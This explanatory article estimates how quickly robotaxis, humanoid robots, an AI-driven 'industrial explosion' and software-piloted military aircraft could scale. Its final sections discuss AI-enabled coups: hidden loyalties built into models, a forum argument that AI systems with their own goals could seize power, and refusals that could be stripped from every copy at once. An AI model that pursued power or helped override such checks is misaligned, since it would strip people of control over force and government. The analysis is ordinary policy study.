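The Federal Highway Administration counts about 285 million registered motor vehicles in the United States, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis puts sales of new cars and light trucks at about 16 million a year. If every new vehicle had the equipment from tomorrow and replaced one without it, changing the whole fleet would take:

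285 million ÷ 16 million per year ≈ 18 years

That is optimistic, because carmakers introduce new equipment gradually. If the share of new vehicles with the equipment rose evenly from zero to 100 percent over ten years, carmakers would sell 80 million equipped vehicles in that time. Replacing the remaining 205 million vehicles would take almost 13 more years, for a total of about 23. The process would take longer still if some of the equipped vehicles wore out before the last old ones did.

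Even with a new factory, driverless cars would still be a small share of the vehicles on American roads. Tesla plans to build a plant near Berlin that could make up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, IT之家 reports. If Tesla sent all of them to the United States, they would make up about a sixteenth of annual vehicle sales there. Waymo's planned 20,000 cars would be 0.007 percent of the vehicles on American roads.

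Robotaxis could take over much of the country's driving sooner than that, because each one drives more miles a day than a private car. Herger's figures suggest that Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in California in the third quarter, and that each drove about 90 miles a day with passengers. The average American vehicle covers about 32 miles a day. At those rates, around 100 million robotaxis could cover as many miles as today's 285 million vehicles, and carmakers could build them in a little over six years at the current rate of sales. But many people travel at the same hours, so a fleet that small would leave a lot of commuters waiting during the morning rush.

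## How fast could trained robots spread through factories?

Robotaxi companies can buy vehicles from an industry that sells about 16 million a year in the United States alone, but no industry of that size makes general-purpose robots yet. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each type factories made in 2025 and how quickly annual output was doubling.

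| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Quadrupeds mainly do inspection, security and surveillance work, and Chinese companies sell the simplest ones for about $1,600. Humanoid output is growing fastest, but from a very small base. Few humanoids can do much useful work yet, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. This demand is a poor guide to how many humanoids factories would buy. If output kept doubling at the rate in the table, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031, though Denain and Rivière consider this projection much more speculative than those for other robots.

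### Humanoids in 2026

Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 16,000 humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports for all of 2025. Shipments for the first nine months of 2026 exceeded 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which means a doubling time of just under seven months.

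Humanoid robot shipments in China are growing faster than Morgan Stanley first expected. In January, it predicted 14,000 shipments for 2026. It later doubled that figure and in June raised it again, to 50,000, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

But nobody has an exact count. The table shows four estimates for the first half of 2026. IDC's comes from Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), and the other three come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

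| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | Over 30,000 |

The highest figure is nearly 60 percent above the lowest, even though it leaves out every maker outside China. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since some companies sell robots with a humanlike upper body on wheels. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites a worldwide count of just over 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, while the company figures on the Chinese industry site CNMRA add up to at least 19,000.

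Few of these robots went to factories. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026), more than 60 percent of the first half's shipments were for entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 19 percent were for service work such as guiding visitors, 13 percent for manufacturing and 5 percent for warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70 percent, but that category might include robots rented out for shows. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney.

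The factory robots offer some early evidence of how quickly trained robots can be copied. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running. Later copies took one to two weeks each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), so most of the work was evidently in solving the task the first time.

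AgiBot has found it harder to increase the number of robots. It expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that by September it had made only 20,000 in total. More than 5,000 of those date from 2025 or earlier, so AgiBot would have to ship at least 25,000 robots in the last three months of the year to reach even the low end of its target.

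### What a sudden jump in demand could do

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots became good enough within a few years to do most manual work. Buyers would then want far more robots than factories could make, and manufacturers would have little trouble raising money. To gauge how fast output might grow, they look at products that countries suddenly needed in large numbers during a war. The table shows how many times larger output became each year before and after demand jumped, and the ratio of the two growth rates.

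| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

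Denain and Rivière use ratios of 1.4 to 2.2, from the cases they consider most comparable. Rubber and drones fall on opposite sides of that range. The American rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with enormous government funding. Drone makers started in small workshops rather than ordinary factories and reached more than two million drones a year.

The study assumes that by the end of 2027, factories will be making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that rate every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. If demand for robots jumps at that point, annual growth would rise to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold, which is 2.5 multiplied by the ratios. After three years of this, factories would be making roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year.

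A wartime government can order a car company to make tanks, but people who want to buy robots have no such power. On the other hand, a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labor might attract more private money than any product in the historical cases did. We also can't tell from those cases which part or process would run short first.

### Factories, workers and gearboxes

Robot output can't rise far above its current trend until new factories open. Tesla's plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after construction started. Denain and Rivière expect robot factories in China to take six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes at least two years. Converting an existing car plant can be much quicker. Ford switched a large factory in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten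 months.

Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The factories would not need many workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so companies could train the staff while the buildings went up.

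Parts are a tighter limit. Most components, including cameras, batteries and bearings, are already available in far larger quantities than robot makers would need. The exception is the precision reducer, a compact gearbox between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The study's calculation for two types is:

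3 million planetary reducers a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 robots

2 million cycloidal reducers a year ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 robots

The real limit is lower, because other machines need the same parts. If humanoid output kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 500,000 a year in about two years. More dexterous hands would lower the limit further. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied that design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. But many early jobs, such as moving boxes, don't require such hands.

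Companies can expand reducer production without the clean rooms that chip factories need. The study expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. With a jump, a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible. But new capacity takes time, so much of the first year would go into building factories. For annual output at the end of 2030, three years after the jump, Denain and Rivière give these ranges:

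| Type | Clearly achievable | Ambitious but plausible | Near or beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

A humanoid running around the clock would work about as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, before subtracting time for charging and repairs. Five to ten million new humanoids would therefore add the working hours of up to 21 to 42 million people each year. Without a jump in demand, shipments would be much lower. TechNode reports a forecast of 500,000 humanoid shipments by 2030, and Omdia expects shipments of advanced robots to pass one million a year in the early 2030s.

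### Upgrading the robots already installed

New software could also make existing machines more useful, as an over-the-air update can for a car. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. They installed more than 600,000 that year, so they must have retired nearly 200,000. About 2 million of the robots in use are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

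*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. They couldn't see or adapt, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, often at great cost. According to All About Industries, the International Federation of Robotics now expects robots to learn tasks for themselves, partly from simulated data, and to take instructions in ordinary language.

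But the IFR's figures don't show how many of the robots could run such software. A typical older arm repeats a stored path and has no camera, and its controller was not designed for a large model. The owner would have to add cameras, a computer and perhaps a new gripper. This can work, since the UR5e that folded shirts with π0.7 is an industrial arm, but a technician would have to visit each machine. The factory would also need a different job for the arm, because a robot that makes the same weld every 40 seconds gains little from being able to do other tasks.

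Converting installed robots would give factories a one-time gain. If one in ten of the 5 million were worth converting, that would make 500,000 robots more adaptable, fewer than the number of new robots factories buy in a year. At the other extreme, if software doubled the useful work of all 5 million, the gain would equal about eight years of growth at the current rate of 9 percent a year.

Factories have room for many more robots. They have 152 industrial robots per 10,000 employees worldwide, according to the IFR, compared with 1,066 in South Korea. Raising the rest of the world to South Korea's level would require about 30 million more robots, which would take 50 years to install at the current rate.

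### When robots build robots

Everything so far assumes that people run the factories. Robotic arms already help make other robots, and Counterpoint Research reports that Tesla and Figure AI plan to use their own robots on new production lines. Each batch of robots could eventually help make a larger batch, but Denain and Rivière mostly leave this effect out of their estimates because it would matter only after companies had deployed many capable robots.

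Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call the result an industrial explosion. They divide it into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. A worker might wear a camera and an earpiece while a model watches and gives advice, so a novice could use an expert's knowledge without years of training. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double workers' productivity, that better-run companies could triple output, and that moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. Multiplied together and rounded down, these gives a tenfold increase in physical output. The factors may overlap, though, because the best-run companies probably do well partly by attracting the best workers.

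People can work only so efficiently, so in the second stage robots also take over physical work, including making robots. A network of factories would do this collectively, with some machines making parts for others, rather than a single robot building a copy of itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and Davidson and Hadshar expect something similar for machines.

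They expect all this to start later than rapid progress in software. Developers have plenty of records of office work to train on, while data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. Physical work is also more varied than, for example, AI research, and it can go wrong in ways that purely digital tasks don't.

Once it starts, physical growth should also be slower at first. The computing power that AI chips provide per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Robot technology may take one to four years to improve as much. The delay between generations of robots is also longer. A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but it would need years to make millions of robots. A complex factory also takes longer to build than a model takes to train.

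### How long the first doubling might take

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take with today's physical technology and plenty of capable AI to control it.

One way to estimate how fast factories could expand is to compare what they produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about 48 percent of their physical capital. If all of that value went into new factories and equipment, the capital could double in roughly two years. Better management by AI might make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to about a year or less.

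The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average worker would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that is today's price, which is based on using existing factories, and growth this fast would require new factories. Building them in weeks would also cost much more than building them in a year or two. After further adjustments, the answer is again about a year, though Davidson and Hadshar have less confidence in this method.

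The note gives somewhat inconsistent estimates of the time to the first doubling, with "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Either would be faster than the pace of the past six years.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs fell in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a more intelligent workforce should learn faster from the same amount of production. The note suggests a lower limit of days or weeks for the doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but robots need steel and computer chips, which animals don't.

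### Binder's calculation

In an August 2026 essay, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the growth rate from government statistics on the whole economy. He assumes that AI can do all the work people do, at a competitive cost, but that nobody invents anything else. His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the details.

He starts with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much aluminum, electricity and machining manufacturers used for each dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017 and divide the economy into about 400 industries.

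These figures make it possible to work out what a growing economy has to produce. Some output is used up in making other goods, some replaces worn-out equipment, and some becomes new equipment. If people consumed nothing, the balance would be:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

- **x** is the list of what each industry produces in a year.
- **A** gives the materials, energy and services that each industry uses per dollar of output.
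- **D** gives the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and equipment per dollar of output.
- **B** gives the value of the buildings and equipment that each industry needs per dollar of annual output.
- **g** is the growth rate.

The equation is easy to solve when there is only one industry. Suppose, for example, that a dollar of output uses 40 cents of materials and energy and 5 cents of replacements, and requires a dollar's worth of equipment. The remaining 55 cents can buy new equipment, so g is 0.55 a year and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.55, or about 15 months. If people consumed 45 of those 55 cents, g would fall to 0.10, and doubling would take about seven years.

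With 400 industries, growth also depends on the size of each industry relative to the others. An economy with too many shops and too few machine-tool makers will run short of equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate that an economy with many industries could sustain, and the mix of industries that achieves it. In Binder's result, machinery makes up 17 percent of output and construction nearly 20 percent, compared with 1 percent and 5 percent in the United States today.

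Today's economy grows far more slowly because it runs out of workers. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Investing more in factories would achieve little, since there would be no one to staff them. If factories could also make the workers, an economy could invest its output in more of both.

Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour. If it worked all 8,760 hours in a year, it would do about $260,000 worth of work, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. He also includes the cost of the chips that run the controlling software.

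The table shows how the doubling time changes with each complication the series adds. In the right-hand column, plants run day and night with normal stops for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Plants used as today | Plants used day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
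| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Construction delays matter because materials in a half-finished factory produce nothing. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. In a later part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he sets the delay separately for each industry, and the result hardly changes.

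The essay's doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output is 20 months, about twice the time for full reinvestment without construction delays. With delays and a similar level of consumption, the series' estimate is 2.2 years, or 26 months. People would still get richer quickly, because their consumption would double as fast as the economy.

### Starting from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also calculates how long the United States would need to reach that mix without cutting anyone's current consumption. Output of machinery and metals could double within months because both industries are now small. Electricity would take longer because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment.

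Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. Energy output would double in about four years and again in roughly another two. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year, if plants ran day and night, and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Taking apart existing buildings and machines for reuse would save at most a few months, because much of what the country owns is housing and people still need most of the rest. Starting with a small investment would cause a longer delay, but a limited one, because a sector that doubles every year soon catches up. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13 percent of national income in automated production doubles the whole economy's output in about five years. Investing 0.1 percent doubles it in about twelve.

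Natural resources would slow this growth without ending it. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost have a small effect. Oil is the exception, because quadrupling the economy would use up most of the remaining supply. According to Binder's series, an economy that used only electricity from solar panels or nuclear plants would double in about a year and a half instead of just under one year, not counting construction delays.

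### How far to trust a one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate agrees with Binder's, but the two aren't independent. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the method based on factories' output, and he cites the note in his series among the estimates that match his own. Both estimates also assume that AI can do all the work.

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. He concedes that current systems are far from doing every remote job and that he has failed to automate his own. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, so the machinery can do skilled work under competent control. For now, π0.7's success rate of 60 to 80 percent on unfamiliar tasks is too low for a factory without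 people.

The cost of robots matters more than Binder's essay suggests. He writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect the growth rate. Growth would still be very fast, but in his series the same increase lengthens the economy's doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years with plants used as they are today.

The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a more general objection in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They argue from US data that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Growth then depends on the tasks that people still do, which they call weak links. Even very fast progress elsewhere adds little if every product still needs one of those tasks.

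Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. That is a little more than four doublings, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks too. His reply works best if those tasks are easy to learn. If they were an electrician's, most of the displaced workers would first need a four-year apprenticeship, unless AI-directed work of the kind Davidson and Hadshar describe could shorten it.

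Using 2017 production methods probably makes the estimate too low, since factories without people wouldn't need offices, canteens or cabs on their vehicles. But the tables record dollars, so they can hide a shortage of one particular part, which could make the estimate too high. Binder models robot manufacturing as a blend of existing industries: 40 percent machinery, 30 percent electronics, 20 percent motor vehicles and 10 percent electrical equipment. Precision reducers don't appear separately, although they are the part most likely to hold up production in the next few years.

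Chips may be a similar case. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that factories might struggle to double their output of the most advanced chips every year, however much money they had. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delays by building more capacity. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that the problem might be hidden because his tables count chipmaking as part of a larger industry.

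Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since people need only so many cars. Demand would probably last through the first few doublings, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth would depend on people wanting things that hardly anyone can afford now, or on rival countries building just for the sake of it, since an arms race, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, has no natural limit.

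The calculation gives the fastest growth that known production methods allow, and actual growth may be much slower. A person who shared Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) online wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder partly accepts this in his series. He writes that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right, but that this is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

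## What changes for armed forces when skill can be installed?

An armed force can use only as many weapons as it has trained people to operate. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2018), an audit for the US Congress, cites Air Force estimates that developing a fighter pilot who can lead combat missions takes about five years and costs $3 million to $11 million. Sandboxx News' *How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* (2023) reproduces figures from the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that put the cost of training a pilot at $1.1 million for a C-17 transport plane, $5.6 million for an F-16 fighter and $10.2 million for an F-35A, in 2018 dollars. At that rate, each additional thousand F-35A pilots costs about $10 billion to train.

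### Why training more pilots is slow

The US Air Force has been about 2,000 pilots short for more than twenty years, and more than half of the missing pilots are fighter pilots, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Want Combat Airpower?* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026) puts the shortage at 1,900 in fiscal year 2024, about 10 percent of the 19,136 pilots the service needed. The Air Force aims to train about 1,500 new pilots a year and has missed that target.

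A bigger flight school wouldn't be enough to end the pilot shortage, because new pilots still have to learn from experienced pilots in combat squadrons. Suppose a squadron has 30 pilots, at least 60 percent of them must be experienced, and a newcomer takes two years to reach that level. The squadron has room for 12 newcomers at a time and can take in six a year, however many the school trains. Pilots also quit, and officials told GAO that career dissatisfaction was one reason for the shortage.

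If software can fly the aircraft, each additional aircraft needs only a copy of that software, and losing one in combat doesn't reduce the air force's skill. Pilots have to fly regularly to stay proficient, while software can sit in a stored aircraft for years without getting worse.

### Small drones in Ukraine

Drone operators need much less training than fighter pilots. In 2014 GAO reported that the Air Force spent about $65,000 to train each pilot of its large remotely controlled aircraft. The small first-person-view (FPV) attack drones that both sides use in Ukraine are simpler still. Operators steer them by watching video from the drone's camera, and Ukrainian schools teach the basics in weeks.

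Vladimir Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. Ukraine's defense ministry bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones that year and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, or about 12,000 a day. If one operator could fly ten a day, 1,200 operators on duty could use them all, not counting the people who prepare and launch the drones. Because the drones are so cheap and the courses so short, training limits their use much less than it limits the use of fighters. But each operator can fly only one drone at a time and needs a working radio link.

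So far, software has mostly taken over the last moments of a drone's flight. The operator picks a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Going from 15 to 75 percent would produce as many additional hits as making five times as many drones.

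Few drones had this guidance when Bondar wrote. Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with it in 2024, roughly 0.5 percent of its drones. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year, enough for 0.7 percent of the FPV drones Ukraine planned to buy. Auterion isn't the only supplier, so the true share was probably higher.

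This type of guidance replaces a few difficult seconds of an operator's work. A person still finds the target, decides to attack it and flies most of the route, so the number of drones each person can use hardly changes. A machine that searches an area and chooses its own targets, or software that plans a mission for a whole group of aircraft, would raise that number a great deal. These machines can also make worse mistakes. One that chooses targets may attack a bus, whereas a drone that loses track of a tank usually just misses.

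### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The most ambitious American attempt to replace pilots' skill with software is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program. Its uncrewed jets will fly alongside piloted fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered at least 150 by the end of the decade from General Atomics and Anduril, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Three months later it was planning for at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick's (2026) *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. Each jet will cost less than a third as much as an F-35, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*.

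The Air Force had 1,098 fighters in May 2026. Adding 500 CCAs would give it nearly half that number of combat aircraft again without requiring more pilots in cockpits. But the service intends CCAs to support crewed fighters, not replace them, and it wants 1,558 crewed fighters by 2035. At one pilot each, the 460 additional fighters would need 460 more pilots, and training them would cost between $1.4 billion and $5.1 billion by the Air Force's estimates. For now, the program makes each pilot more useful but does not resolve the pilot shortage.

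The Air Force is buying the aircraft and the software that flies them separately. Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to supply the software in two six-month rounds, and the service plans to choose a main provider by summer 2027, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Anduril's first Ohio-built jet left the production line in July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*), so the first jets will be about a year old before the Air Force chooses their main software provider. Human pilots could not be chosen that late, because their training would have had to start years earlier.

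Buying this way works only if the same software can run on different aircraft. The Air Force has published a standard design for connecting software to aircraft. The three suppliers flew their software on prototypes of the General Atomics and Anduril jets early in 2026, and control passed from one company's program to another's mid-flight, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026). It is unclear from that account whether any one program flew both jets.

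Shield AI's Hivemind is a clearer case of skill transferring between types of aircraft. The software has flown a modified F-16, the General Atomics MQ-20 and a small jet designed as a practice target. These aircraft differ greatly in size and speed, so Shield AI had to adapt and test the software for each one. As with π0.7 on different robot arms, a developer can carry over much of what the software does but has to fit it to the new machine.

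### What still takes time

If the makers deliver the first 150 CCAs by the end of 2030 and reach 500 by the end of 2032, they will have to build an average of 175 a year in 2031 and 2032, close to the 191 F-35s that Lockheed Martin delivered to all its customers in 2025. *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that General Atomics has brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help it meet the demand. Aircraft usually arrive several years after the government orders them, and then a unit has to learn to work with them.

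A finished aircraft also has to be fit to fly. The Congressional Research Service reports that Air Force aircraft were available 53.9 percent of the time in 2024, down from 72.9 percent in 1994, as their average age rose from 17 to 32 years. New jets should do better, but a software pilot can't fly an aircraft that is waiting for a spare part. The Air Force is also short of maintenance workers, and installing a model doesn't replace them. It doesn't supply missiles either, and an aircraft that has run out of weapons can do little except observe.

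One round of testing can cover every jet that runs the same version of the software, but some of the conditions that matter most don't occur in peacetime. An enemy also studies how a drone behaves and changes tactics to defeat it, so software that did well in tests may do badly a year later against new jamming.

If the remedy is new software, a force can send it to thousands of drones in days, which is a large advantage over retraining thousands of operators, but installing a new radio means opening up every drone. Both sides in Ukraine have also countered jamming by controlling some drones through a long optical fiber, which needs a human operator and hardly any new software. Installed skill is therefore an alternative to simpler solutions, some of which work better.

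Commanders are another limit. Someone has to decide what a hundred uncrewed aircraft should do, check that friendly troops are out of the way, and take responsibility for the result. Software can prepare these decisions quickly, but an officer who needs two minutes to consider each attack can approve only 30 an hour, however large the fleet is.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

US policy doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the department is largely free to interpret. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary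 can waive this review in urgent cases.

A drone that follows a target its operator selected counts as semi-autonomous, so it doesn't need the senior review. This is the same distinction as the one between guidance in the last moments and choosing targets, and it may be hard to maintain in practice. If software offers an operator a list of targets and the operator accepts nearly all of them within seconds, a person has formally made each choice, but the software has done most of the selecting.

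No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a United Nations resolution to hold more talks on them, with three against and 15 abstentions. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in a group of experts that was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement that nearly everyone else supports. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that doesn't can be the same machine with different software.

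### Could a small state outgun a large one?

If machines can build and operate weapons, population may matter less in war. Binder argues that a small state with automated industry could field far more firepower than a much more populous state without it. The small state would need no workers in its arms factories and fewer and fewer soldiers. He adds that many countries have enough raw materials for a huge industrial base, and that if output doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production.

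An invented example shows how much this depends on the rival. Suppose one country has 5 million people and another 100 million, with the same output per person. The smaller one has to grow 20-fold to catch up:

log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 doublings

The smaller country must grow 20-fold to catch up. If the larger country doesn't automate, this takes a little over four years at one doubling a year, or a little over seven at 20 months per doubling, which is Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. If the larger country starts automating two years after the smaller one and then grows just as fast, the smaller one never catches up, because its head start increases its relative size at most fourfold.

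The smaller country could narrow the gap by spending more of its output on weapons. If it spent 50 percent and its neighbor 5 percent, it would match its neighbor's arms production after a single doubling. That makes Binder's claim more plausible for a heavily militarized state than for an average one.

His own reasoning also counts against a lasting lead. He expects automation to be hard to stop because a country that refuses it would fall behind, and a populous country would have the same reason to automate. The populous country could also act before it fell behind, by cutting off its smaller rival's supply of chips and gearboxes or by attacking the rival's few power plants. Nuclear weapons make it harder still to turn greater output into victory. The argument for a lasting lead holds best where one side can automate and the other can't, perhaps because a third country controls the supply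 of chips, but then the supplier would have much of the power.

### Armies that need few soldiers

Binder makes a similar argument about power within countries. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and citizens have used that need to demand a say in government. He compares a fully automated state to one that is funded by oil and can ignore its people.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this to the seizure of power. Even dictators need personnel to use force and civil servants to govern. If AI systems could do that work, a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company might need hardly anyone's cooperation. The paper argues that if AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattacks, a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Its other two concerns are that someone could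 build hidden loyalties into a system and that a small group could have sole access to the most capable models.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If a plot needs N people and each has a probability p of refusing or reporting it, the chance that nobody does is:

(1 − p)^N

If p is 1 percent, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1 percent chance of staying intact, while one that needs 20 has an 82 percent chance. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but soldiers watch one another, so one refusal can lead to many, and fear can stop anyone from refusing.

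There is good evidence that soldiers' reluctance can hinder an attempt to seize power. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but lawmakers still managed to meet and vote against the decree. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders halfheartedly. Machines that followed the same orders promptly might have prevented the vote. But soldiers have also helped carry out many successful coups, so the check that automation would remove has never been reliable.

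There is good reason to doubt that such a coup could happen soon, because armies are nowhere near automated enough. The CCA program still depends on pilots, maintenance crews and commanders, and a plotter would need to control most of a country's forces. This reason for doubt would weaken as armies automated more.

Another reply is that software could be a stronger check than people. If a developer trains a model to refuse clearly illegal orders, every copy should refuse them, and threats or promises of promotion won't change that. But anyone able to replace the model could remove that refusal from every machine at once, whereas someone plotting a coup with human soldiers has to win them over unit by unit. Whether automated forces make coups easier therefore depends a great deal on who can install new versions and how many people have to agree first.

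A plotter would also have to trust the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take power instead, since few people would be left to control them. That risk might make a cautious plotter hesitate, but it does little to protect everyone else, because a reckless one could go ahead and lose control.

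### Who controls the updates

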